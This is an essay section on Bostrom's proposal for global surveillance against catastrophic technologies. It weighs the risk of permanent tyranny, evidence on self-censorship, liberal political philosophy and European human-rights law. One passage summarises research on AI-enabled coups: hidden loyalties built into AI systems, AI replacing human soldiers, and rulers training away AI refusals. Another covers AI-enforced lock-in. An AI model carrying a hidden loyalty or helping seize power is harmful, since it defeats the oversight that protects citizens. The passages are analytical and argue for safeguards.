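The Panopticon would give its operators a record of nearly every conversation in the world. Bostrom acknowledges that such power could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He also warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a regime that captured a world government might never let anybody try an alternative. But he doesn't weigh these dangers against the attacks. People eventually recover from most disasters, so a permanent tyranny might be worse than the attacks.

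### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments control the economy, the armed forces and the media to try to remake human behaviour. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main regimes didn't last long. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks their short duration was mostly luck rather than inevitable.

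The Nazis fell only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was secure even while millions of their people starved. Their systems changed when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work for themselves again, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up.

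Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they found that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then learn little from the rest of the world and might fall so far behind that other countries could easily remove it. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, because there would be no free countries for its officials to envy and no rivals to keep up with.

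Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan agrees that any world government would begin democratically, but he worries about what would happen if it later decayed and there were no free country left outside it.

He thinks better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but probably wouldn't make totalitarian rule last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and cameras would do little to expose them. He worries more about brain scans that could detect doubters, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that would let a dictator live indefinitely.

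AI may have weakened that reassurance since 2008. Officials would have to wear freedom tags too, and software could search decades of what a rising politician had said at home. A sceptic who never voiced a doubt would still escape notice, but reformers need allies and can hardly find them without sharing their doubts. The tags might do some of what Caplan expected brain scans to do.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork, but the 250-fold gap between the last two matters more than their exact size, because Bostrom's argument calls for a global institution that no country could defy. Such an institution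 would not have to replace every national government, but it would move the world some way towards the single state that Caplan considers more dangerous.

### The people a ruler needs

Rulers have always depended on other people to watch, arrest and shoot their opponents. Hanson (2021) explains in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that a government falls when people who hold a large enough share of the local military power organise a rebellion. To prevent this, a totalitarian government can hide spies among the population and try to stop people from telling each other that they want to rebel. It can watch its own officials even more closely.

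But informers can lie, police officers can look away, and soldiers can refuse to fire. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, they had tanks in Moscow, but the troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informers. If each freedom tag set off one alert a month, the Panopticon would need only about one officer for every 1,800 people. Those officers would wear tags themselves, so they would struggle to plan a mutiny.

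*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at military planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

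They recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check for hidden loyalties, and that several independent parties get access to the most powerful systems. An AI police force that reliably refused illegal orders might restrain a ruler better than frightened human officers would. However, a ruler who controlled its training could remove the refusals, which is much easier than changing the consciences of an army.

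Caplan was less worried about exclusive access, because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long enough to dominate the world. He may be right about other governments, which can spy on each other and build their own systems. His argument is less reassuring about a coup at home, because the plotters might need their advantage for only a few days.

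AI could also weaken rulers' economic reasons to treat people well. A government that got nearly all its income from machines would have little to fear from a strike. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the unlikely but extreme possibility that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy so much that it breaks democratic institutions.

AI might let a regime that had taken power last far longer than any government in history. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could make this possible. A regime could store a detailed record of its goals without loss, since computers can keep many copies and correct errors. It could then build AI institutions to pursue those goals, test them regularly, and restore an earlier version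 of any system that drifted. That would solve the succession problem that ended Stalinism and Maoism. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and it could defend itself.

This argument describes a possible outcome rather than predicting it. It assumes that engineers can make AI reliably follow a chosen set of goals, which today's methods can't guarantee. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges such an outcome not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours also warns that a totalitarian government could capture the institutions that monitor people for other global risks, which is the danger with Bostrom's system.

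### Does AI surveillance keep rulers in power?

The best quantitative evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest with data on AI firms and government contracts to investigate whether face recognition helps the government suppress unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019.

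MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes a cycle in which local unrest led governments in China to buy more face-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest and stimulated further innovation. This weakens the hope that repression will make a country fall behind technologically. Caplan thought stagnation would eventually expose an isolated totalitarian state to stronger neighbours, but China's surveillance industry grew in an economy that was open to the world.

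The study measures unrest, not how long governments survive. China's central government was not close to falling in those years, so fewer protests don't prove that face recognition prolonged its rule. The records of unrest also come from a database built on news reports, and surveillance might make protests harder to report as well as harder to hold. The study therefore provides fairly strong evidence that this technology helps an existing autocracy control unrest, but little evidence about whether it could turn a democracy into an autocracy.

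Newer evidence on democracies is qualitative. In their 2026 comparison of six AI systems, Sania and colleagues treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt. One is "anticipatory repression", intimidating or punishing people before they have organised any opposition. Another is "symbolic safeguards", procedures that look like accountability but that nobody meaningfully enforces. They also found that some of the systems encoded protected characteristics in a way that identified members of vulnerable groups. These findings don't show that the democracies they studied are turning into dictatorships, but they do show that a government inclined that way could build on existing systems and practices.

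### Weighing a survivable disaster against a permanent one

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both extinction and an "unrecoverable dystopia" would do that. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (Ord 2020, *The precipice*). In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gives the example of a totalitarian regime that gains global power and enslaves people.

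According to the EA Forum, Ord distinguishes dystopias by how many of the people in them want to live that way. In an "enforced" dystopia, the kind people usually imagine, some people want it and impose it on the rest. In an "undesired" dystopia nobody wants it, and in a "desired" one most people do. A surveillance state could begin as undesired and become desired if it controlled education and punished dissent for long enough.

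Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity, which would mean more than 1.2 billion deaths. The survivors could probably rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a larger share of its population. Bostrom also defines an existential version of his hypothesis, in which the disaster must cause extinction or permanently blight humanity's potential. A permanent global tyranny would meet that higher threshold. It might also kill enough people to meet the lower one, since about a quarter of Cambodia's population died in three years under the Khmer Rouge.

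The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *r* be the amount by which surveillance reduces the chance of a devastating attack, and *D* the loss that the attack would cause. Let *q* be the amount by which surveillance increases the chance of lock-in, and *T* the loss from lock-in. Surveillance then does more good than harm if

*r* × *D* > *q* × *T*

and the two sides are equal when *q* = *r* × *D*/*T*.

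Suppose that surveillance would cut the chance of a devastating attack this century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, so *r* is 0.08. Suppose also that an attack would destroy half the value of one century of civilisation before people recovered, so *D* is 0.5, and that a totalitarian world state would destroy half the value of each of ten centuries, so *T* is 5. The break-even value of *q* is then 0.08 × 0.5/5, or 0.008. Surveillance would be worth having only if it raised the chance of lock-in this century by less than 0.8 percentage points.

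Caplan's guess of 25 per cent over a thousand years is about 2.8 per cent a century if the risk is constant. That is three and a half times the break-even figure, so in this example the system would fail the test if it led to a single world state and his guess was right.

The answer depends on whether the attack would cause extinction. If extinction destroyed all the value of the future and a permanent tyranny destroyed half of it, *D* would be twice *T*, and people could accept an increase of up to 16 percentage points in the risk of lock-in. If people could recover from the attack but the tyranny was permanent, almost any increase would be too much. The case for surveillance is therefore much stronger against a pathogen that could kill everyone than against bombs that could destroy some cities.

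The assumption that tyranny destroys half the value of the future is arbitrary, and *T* could be much smaller for a milder regime. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating every future as either excellent or nearly worthless. A surveillance state might permanently forbid political opposition but leave people prosperous and otherwise fairly free. That would be a serious loss, though much smaller than the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

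*r* could also be smaller than it looks. Caplan observes that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such governments deal better with dangers they take seriously, as when Stalin made nuclear weapons the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. A surveillance state might therefore be good at catching the attackers it expected but slow to learn of an accident in one of its own laboratories.

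Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. But he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. This is a reason to doubt a high estimate of *r*. We should doubt estimates of *q* too, because nobody has measured either number, and multiplying a guess by an almost endless loss can justify nearly anything. The formula also leaves out any rights that governments should respect whatever the odds.

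### Would a surveillance state create the dangers it was meant to prevent?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that Bostrom's global surveillance state would be a mistake even if we cared only about survival and not about freedom or privacy.

Tabarrok borrows part of his reasoning from AI safety researchers, who worry that an AI with almost any goal would seek power because power is useful for most goals. Similarly, a state that had to prevent catastrophes far into the future would have to stay in power, so it would treat dissent as a threat. He thinks at least 15 per cent of the population would strongly resent and resist such a state, so killing the dissenters could itself be a catastrophe on the scale that Bostrom describes. The state would also hold back harmless inventions, because new industries create rivals, as when Europe's landowners lost influence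 to merchants and industrialists.

He also doubts that the state would use its powers well. Governments could already tax pollution, but most subsidise fossil fuels and farming instead, because small organised groups benefit and the cost to everyone else is spread thinly. A world state could spread such costs over billions more people. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to put down rebellions, and have reason to look for even more destructive technologies to stay ahead of its subjects.

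Several readers replied that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation and misrepresents him in other ways too. For instance, Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make it "trivial" to stop states from using a weapon destructively. Tabarrok takes this to mean that a government with enough power would do the right thing, but a government might not choose a solution even if it is simple.

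Tabarrok also presents the surveillance as a way to stop dangerous technologies from being invented, but Bostrom thinks effective policing and global governance would make it safe to continue technological development. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. These points weaken the prediction of stagnation, though a government able to suppress those acts could suppress many others.

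These corrections are largely fair, but someone can accept everything Bostrom actually claims and still agree with Tabarrok's main objection, that the system would do more harm than good. The essay explains why a surveillance state might oppress people but doesn't show how likely this is, which is its main weakness. Many people resent their governments without resisting them, and most governments don't kill everyone who resists.

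One reader suggested that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no reason to execute dissenters, since they would pose no threat to it. Such a state would be less likely to commit a massacre, but nobody could ever remove it. Another reader proposed unusually strong surveillance only until the period of greatest danger had passed. Tabarrok replied that this would work only if people had a reliable way to take the surveillance powers back.

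### Could a state build the system and leave it switched off?

Bostrom's proposal to hold most of the system in reserve until an emergency is meant to avoid some of these dangers. He quotes an objection from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a law that requires cameras in every home but lets police activate them only with a warrant. The police might respect the rules for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle, and later officials could use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

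The objection is strong because the system might exist for a long time before an emergency justifies using it. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a discovery that would justify switching it on, and a 1 in 100 chance that a leader who would abuse it comes to power. The abusive leader would come first about ten times out of eleven.

That calculation covers one country, but Bostrom's argument requires nearly every country to have the system. If each of about 195 countries had a 1 in 100 chance each year of coming under such a leader, roughly two would do so every year. Many countries already have rulers who jail their opponents, and those rulers would have the system from the start.

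Bostrom replies that engineers could build in safeguards. The system might operate only with the permission of several independent parties and show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve one.

The safeguards would depend on the people holding the keys. A ruler who controlled the courts and police could replace or threaten key-holders inside the country, so at least some would have to live abroad. But foreign key-holders might refuse permission in a real emergency, perhaps because their own governments were hostile to the country that needed help. If a global institution held the keys instead, a group that captured it could switch on the system everywhere.

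If publishing the evidence of an emergency would help attackers, an honest government would have to ask citizens to take its claim on trust, and a dishonest government could make the same claim. A small group of judges or foreign scientists could examine the evidence in secret, but the public would still have to trust them.

Sanchez's claim that surveillance is hard to dismantle has exceptions. Section 702, the NSA's foreign surveillance law, lapsed because Congress had given it an end date, and standby powers could have one too. But an expired law doesn't remove cameras from people's homes, and a later government could pass a new law.

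Bostrom thinks the standby system might be worth building for protection against Type-1 threats even if it increased the risk of totalitarianism overall. He hopes that a careful system built in calm times would prevent a worse one built in a panic, but this is plausible only if the careful system would satisfy a frightened public. If it didn't, a government that wanted more control would only have to remove the safeguards.

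## When may a liberal state trade privacy for protection?

A dictator could capture the Panopticon, or an officer could use it to spy on a former lover. Even if nobody ever abused it, the people wearing the tags would lose privacy. How much privacy a state may take, and to prevent what kind of threat, depends partly on what privacy is for.

### What privacy protects

James Rachels connects privacy with intimacy in "Why Privacy Is Important" (1975), arguing that people maintain different relationships partly by controlling who knows what about them. A patient tells her doctor things she would hide from her employer. Two friends talk differently once a stranger sits down at their table, and if they wore freedom tags, a stranger might always be listening.

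Privacy also protects dissenters, who need to find each other and argue things out before they go public. It lets people experiment, since they can read about a religion or a political movement and decide against it without consequences. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls this kind of protection "intellectual privacy". Privacy limits other people's power too, because anyone who knows a person's secrets can threaten to reveal them.

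Germany's Constitutional Court linked privacy to democracy in its 1983 judgment on the national census, in a passage quoted by *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*. The court reasoned that people who are unsure whether someone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention by it. Bostrom similarly concedes that people who believed everything they did was "on the record" might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". But he also thinks surveillance might let people trust each other more, which could allow some beneficial practices that a lack of trust holds back.

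### Do people really hold back?

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activities for fear of being watched. The best-known evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared the readership of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. The articles covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

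Readership had been rising before the disclosures, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the earlier months and another to the later ones, and found an immediate drop of over 30 per cent between them. The drop was just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers because of two wars in Gaza.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Readership kept rising after the drop if the Hamas figures are included, but if they are excluded, a monthly gain of about 41,000 views became a monthly loss of about 26,000. Penney thinks the decline may point to a permanent change, but he had only 14 months of data after the disclosures.

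He had no true control group either, because the surveillance potentially affected everyone, though he did compare the articles with others less likely to worry readers. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, praises his careful method but points out that he counted only desktop page views while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move can't easily explain a sudden drop, but it could explain some of the later decline. The review also mentions an earlier study in which Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 per cent.

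In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, part of a later book, Penney describes an effect on tens of millions of people. The drop in views of the 48 articles can't show that on its own, because half a million fewer views a month for 14 months is about seven million views, and some people read several of the articles.

Experiments have found small effects. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive subjects over six weeks. They randomly varied whether each article mentioned the collection of people's data. When it did, readers' comfort with sharing their opinions online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information were 13 per cent lower. But people who by chance received more of these articles did not differ reliably from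 the rest.

The articles raised people's average sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, so the experiment tested the effect of a slight increase in that feeling among people who already thought someone was tracking them. Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies that found no effect, including one in which teaching Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour.

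*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has repeatedly monitored internet traffic. Reminding people of government surveillance made them about 3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest, so the reminder mainly silenced the better informed. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for Bostrom's privacy protections, which would do little for free speech if people didn't believe in them.

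Nobody has tested anything like a freedom tag. The surveillance in these studies is invisible and rarely affects people, while a tag that spoke to its wearer would be hard to forget. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) offers a mathematical model of people who want to dissent but fear punishment. Under perfect surveillance, those who are bold enough defy the authorities and everyone else keeps quiet, however much they disagree. A state that punished only would-be mass murderers would discourage far less dissent, provided people trusted it to stop there.

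### Security as the purpose of the state

Thomas Hobbes gives the state the widest licence to watch. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argues that people set up a sovereign to escape a condition in which anybody might kill anybody else. He thinks this condition is so dangerous for a reason close to Bostrom's. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others, and in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario the weakest person could destroy a city.

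Hobbes lets the sovereign judge what peace and defence require, so a sovereign who thought freedom tags necessary could impose them. He also thinks subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. A state that couldn't stop its citizens from destroying its cities would lose its claim to their obedience.

John Locke replies that people would be foolish to protect themselves from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion. A Type-1 vulnerability weakens this reply because other citizens could then do catastrophic harm, but the ruler would be no less dangerous.

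Modern liberals can accept part of Hobbes's argument. After the September 11 attacks, some people thought citizens should bravely accept more risk for the sake of their rights. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether security might be a precondition for enjoying any rights at all. If rights are worth nothing without security, he writes, then accepting more risk for their sake is misconceived. He draws on Henry Shue's argument in *Basic Rights* that nobody can fully enjoy any right if others can credibly threaten to kill or beat them for using it.

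That argument is much stronger for "easy nukes" than for ordinary terrorism. Americans could still vote, worship and publish after September 11, but they could hardly have done so normally if a city had been destroyed every month. But Shue's point also applies to threats from the police, and both Hobbes and Waldron think security includes more than staying alive. Hobbes includes the other satisfactions that people earn through lawful work. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron finds shortcomings in what he calls the "pure safety conception" and adds the protection of people's way of life. Someone whose life was completely changed by the tag would therefore have lost some security as well as some liberty.

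### May the state act before anyone has done wrong?

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) holds that people answer to society only for conduct that harms others. Preparing a massacre counts, and Mill allows anyone who sees another person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" to step in. But he thinks governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because they can present almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. For example, a government worried about pathogens could say that a biology degree makes an attack easier.

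Mill's example is poison. If people used it only for murder, the state could ban it, but it also has useful purposes. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Mill prefers a register in which the seller records the time, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would hardly inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

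Mill's register works mainly by making punishment likely, but the threat of punishment would not deter the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Officials would have to check the entries before an attack to stop them. That might work for a rare ingredient, but in the "easy nukes" scenario the register would list everyone who had ever bought a window pane or a battery.

Mill also accepts special restrictions on a person who has already been violent when drunk. In both examples, the state starts with a dangerous product or a dangerous person, but the Panopticon starts with neither. Mill lets the state stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime, but that doesn't settle whether it may watch everybody to find out who is preparing one.

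Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, asks when people may prohibit an act that is merely risky. He argues that others may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive but must compensate that person for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. Nozick applies the same principle to restraining people who seem likely to commit crimes.

Compensation would not make the Panopticon unaffordable. Paying $100,000 a year to each of the 800,000 or so innocent people the state might jail would cost $80 billion, about 7 per cent of Bostrom's estimate of the system's cost. It is much more doubtful that any sum could make up for years in prison.

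Nozick also suggests that nobody may prohibit an act that would be harmless without a further decision to do wrong, unless the act is already part of a plan to do that wrong. This would protect a student who learned to engineer viruses with no intention of hurting anyone. It would also make early prevention very difficult, because the student might form a plan to attack only shortly before carrying it out. Yet in a footnote Nozick leaves open whether people may violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror", so even his strict theory does not rule out surveillance in Bostrom's worst cases.

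### What would the state have to prove?

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives basic liberties priority over economic gains and allows the state to limit those liberties only for the sake of liberty. For Rawls, the money the Panopticon might save on prisons would not count as a reason to build it. Protecting civilisation from a Type-1 weapon would be the right kind of reason, because a devastated society can't guarantee anyone's liberties.

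Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom of thought, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest, but it does not include privacy by name. Evidence of chilling effects still matters to a Rawlsian, because surveillance that discourages people from reading and speaking restricts liberties on the list.

Rawls adds that the state may limit liberty of conscience only if it reasonably expects damage to public order, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. If surveillance threatens the same liberty, it should meet the same standard. A government could easily meet it after home-made bombs had destroyed several cities. Before then, Bostrom's proposal would have difficulty meeting it, because the government would have only a philosophical argument about undiscovered technologies, or secret evidence that it couldn't publish without helping attackers. A Rawlsian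 could therefore support the Panopticon after a clear warning but refuse to build it in advance, even though Bostrom says some vulnerabilities would require building it then.

### A power that nobody uses

Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) hold that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) uses the example of a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave lives at his mercy and has reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, and the remedy is to put the power under the control of the people subject to it.

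The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to Snowden's disclosures in a 2013 interview. He argued that the power to read people's emails threatened their liberty, whether or not anyone used it. On this view, Bostrom's standby system would make people less free as soon as engineers installed it, even if it stayed off. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, the European Court of Human Rights has similarly held that the mere threat of surveillance threatens fundamental rights.

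Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so people would be nearly as free as before if officials would almost certainly never switch the cameras on. This disagreement matters less for a standby system than it might seem, because nobody could be confident who would control it decades later.

Republicans can't simply reject surveillance, though. In "easy nukes", everyone would have unchecked power over everyone else's life, which is also domination. Pettit accepts state power if citizens control it and can challenge its decisions, so a republican might accept tags under strong public control. But citizens can't easily challenge an alert that the state refuses to explain because doing so would reveal how to make the weapon.

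### Who gains and who pays?

Waldron's "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003) explains why it can mislead people to describe these choices as a balance between liberty and security, as politicians often do. A balance implies that everybody gives up some liberty and gets some safety in return. After September 11, however, most Americans gave up little liberty. The government detained and questioned mainly Muslims and people from the Middle East, who lost liberty for the sake of the majority's safety.

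Waldron also objects that we aren't supposed to override rights just because doing so has become more useful. He adds that a state with more power against terrorists also has more power against everyone else, and that frightened people may want to see somebody lose a liberty whether or not this makes anyone safer.

Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the image of a pair of scales from the claim that liberty and security trade off, and argues that both are flawed. Collecting everyone's phone records reduced Americans' privacy and seems to have made them almost no safer, while guarding plutonium makes people much safer and takes nothing from most of them. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the image of scales tends to return even after people reject it, especially in arguments about surveillance.

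Waldron's point about distribution applies to the Panopticon even though everybody would wear a tag, because its mistakes would not affect everyone equally. The software would probably raise more false alarms about chemists, biologists and people whose customs were missing from its training data. If members of a group that made up 1 per cent of the population each set off ten times as many false alarms as other people, the group would account for about 9 per cent of all false alarms. Jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter would be the clearest case of a majority making itself safer by taking away other people's liberty.

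Sharing the burden does have a political advantage, because voters have more reason to ask whether a measure is necessary when they have to live with it themselves. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposals for containing "excessive fear". Legislatures would have to approve measures that infringe liberty, and courts would be sceptical of restrictions on specific groups. Liberals face an awkward choice, because targeted monitoring intrudes on far fewer people, but those people may belong to a minority that can't outvote everyone else.

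### Is there a right to privacy at all?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that liberal democracies should accept much more surveillance. They start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but hardly any driver will get the chance to save as many. Technology increases the harm that one person can do, while humans evolved in small groups and care mostly about people nearby and the near future. Persson and Savulescu doubt that people have a moral right to stop others from learning things about them. They treat privacy as an interest that preventing a catastrophe can outweigh. They don't expect surveillance to be enough, and also propose research into biomedical ways to improve people's moral motives.

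Most of their critics have focused on the biomedical proposal. John Harris, replying to their earlier work in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011), argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people need the freedom to do wrong. This objection is weaker against surveillance, because surveillance leaves people free to choose a crime even if it stops them from completing it, and few people would want to protect the freedom to succeed at mass murder.

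Doubts about a right to privacy have some philosophical support. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "The Right to Privacy" (1975) that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, such as those over one's body and property. But her argument does little to justify the Panopticon. A state that makes people wear a device and puts sensors in their homes interferes with their bodies and property, even if they have no separate right to privacy.

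The asymmetry between harm and benefit also applies to the people in charge. An official with access to everyone's conversations could ruin a life more easily than save one, and would have the same limited moral psychology as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge a similar problem with moral enhancement, since imperfect people would have to decide how to use it. Their argument shows that small groups are becoming more dangerous, including any small group that controls a surveillance system.

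### Would the Panopticon pass a court's test?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes necessity to include proportionality, so the interference must not do more harm than the aim justifies.

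The Court applied this test to bulk surveillance in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). British intelligence had intercepted large quantities of communications from internet cables and searched them. The Court accepted that states may use bulk interception to find unknown threats, but ruled that Britain had violated the right to private life. A minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

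The Court asked for safeguards at every stage and said the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to examining them. Bostrom's scheme has some of the right features, such as hidden faces, supervised officers and human review only of suspicious scenes. But it collects far more, because the tag would record arguments in people's kitchens, whereas Britain was mainly intercepting messages that crossed its borders.

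The Panopticon would have trouble meeting the requirement of legality, which is that people must be able to foresee roughly what the law allows officials to do. A law against a known weapon could list its ingredients and the steps in making it, but a law against weapons that nobody has invented would have to let officials investigate anything that looked suspicious.

Whether surveillance is necessary depends on when it is introduced and whether it works. A government could hardly show that it needed cameras in every home before anyone had discovered a weapon that was easy to make. After the discovery it might, if narrower measures had failed and the cameras could detect the preparations. If the weapon were a virus and the preparations looked like ordinary laboratory work, the cameras would not meet the standard of necessity, however serious the danger.

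In the earlier example, surveillance cuts the chance of a devastating attack this century by 8 percentage points. If such an attack would kill 15 per cent of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in one would fall by 1.2 percentage points over the century. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, a slightly larger risk over a century, and it is hard to imagine a court finding a camera in every bedroom a proportionate way to prevent them. This comparison leaves out the collapse that might follow the attack, which could be worse than the deaths. If the attack would kill everyone, the risk would fall by 8 percentage points and humanity's whole future would be at stake, so the answer could well be different.

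The Convention also lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state that had lost several cities could use this power. The power could not justify a standby system, because the state would have to build the system before the emergency. The system would therefore have to pass the ordinary test, and would probably fail while the danger was still hypothetical.

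### Does the 99 per cent limit answer the liberal objection?

Bostrom's argument covers only acts that nearly everyone, say 99 per cent of people, condemns. He thinks even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. A state that kept to this limit would leave nearly all political disagreement alone, which is a real concession to liberals.

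Bostrom's limit differs from Mill's principle because it depends on how many people condemn an act, not on whether the act harms others. In a very religious country, 99 per cent of people might strongly condemn leaving the faith. One per cent of humanity is over 80 million people, and they most need protection from everybody else. Bostrom also mentions a majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", which would give the powerful an extra say. Liberals could repair the limit by requiring both near-universal condemnation and a threat of mass death.

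Nearly everyone condemns destroying a city, but far fewer would condemn owning a battery or growing a virus, and the police would have to interrupt acts like these to prevent the attack. Mill's warning about preventive powers would therefore apply in full.

Some of the savings that Bostrom expects from a fall in ordinary crime also depend on breaking the limit. Many people commit or tolerate crimes such as using drugs, so a system that policed only the acts that 99 per cent of people condemn would lose the savings from reducing those crimes. A government under pressure to justify a trillion-dollar budget would be tempted to police more acts.

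Above all, the limit covers only what the police may stop, while the tags would record everything. The friends at the table would have nothing to fear from an honest police force, but a microphone would still pick up their conversation. To protect their privacy, the state would have to limit what its system observed or kept. It can't do much to limit what the Panopticon observes, because the software has to examine an act before it can classify it as innocent.

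## How would decentralised defence avoid the choice, and where does it fall short?

If nobody could do much damage from their kitchen, the state would have little reason to record what happens there. Buterin's programme, d/acc, aims to make attacks fail or do less harm, so that the police have fewer to prevent.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues, for example, that governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker if computers were more secure, and less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if scientists could make vaccines faster. He also wants supplies of food, power and communications that keep working in a disaster, and tools that help people recognise scams and falsehoods.

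### How much policing could defence replace?

Suppose again that eight people are willing and able to release a pathogen that could kill billions. To keep the expected number of successes at 0.01, the police would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts. If vaccines and clean air contained 99 releases in every 100, the police would have to stop only 87.5 per cent. If fewer than one release in 800 got past the defences, the police wouldn't have to stop any.

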